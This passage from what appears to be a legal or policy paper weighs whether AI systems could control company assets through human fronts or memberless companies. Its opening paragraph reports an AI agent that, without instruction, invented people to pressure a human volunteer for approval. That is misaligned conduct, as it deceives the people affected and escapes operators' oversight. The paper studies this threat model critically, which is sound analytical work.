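The case shows that an AI agent can invent people and use them to influence a human without anyone telling it to deceive. A program would need at least that ability to trick someone into acting as its front. But the agent was trying to complete a task its operators had set, not to acquire property. It also failed with the first person it is known to have pressed for approval, who had good reason to be suspicious of unfamiliar code. Someone offered an easy fee for signing a form might be less careful.

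An AI system would also have to keep deceiving a front for much longer. The agents' actions lasted from 25 to 28 July, whereas Colin would have to believe in his invented employer for as long as the company existed. The volunteer's refusal fits LoPucki's doubt that a program could keep up a false human identity, but one failed attempt does not show how often such deception would work.

### How the displacement argument changes

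The evidence somewhat supports the premise that people want AI systems to control assets. Andon Labs provided money, premises and staff for this. But it did not want to hide its ownership or give up its power to intervene, so its example is weak evidence of demand for either memberless companies or fronts. No one has tested whether AI systems themselves want lasting control of assets.

There is limited evidence that a human front can give an AI system control of a company's assets. Luna could hire and direct people under a human owner, which suggests that a cooperative owner is enough for the daily running of a small business. There is no case of an owner staying cooperative once the company had become rich and he could take the money. There is also no memberless company to compare with one owned by a front.

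Whether the law can prevent memberless companies more easily than it can stop fronts is harder to judge. The Scottish rule cut registrations within weeks, so a change in the law can quickly make one legal form less attractive. The formation businesses' behaviour suggests that rules about hidden owners are difficult to enforce, which supports the claim that fronts are hard to stop. But memberless companies may also be hard to prevent, because a state that cannot identify a company's owner will struggle to discover that the company has none.

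The weakest premise is still that people who lose access to memberless companies would want control enough to accept a front. In Scotland, founders visibly moved to a form that did not require them to name anyone, and more than half of the lost registrations did not reappear under that form. This counts against the prediction that most people would choose a front first. It leaves open what they would do if no unregulated form remained, since the Scottish figures do not show how many founders hired nominees, and founders could have registered an invented name.
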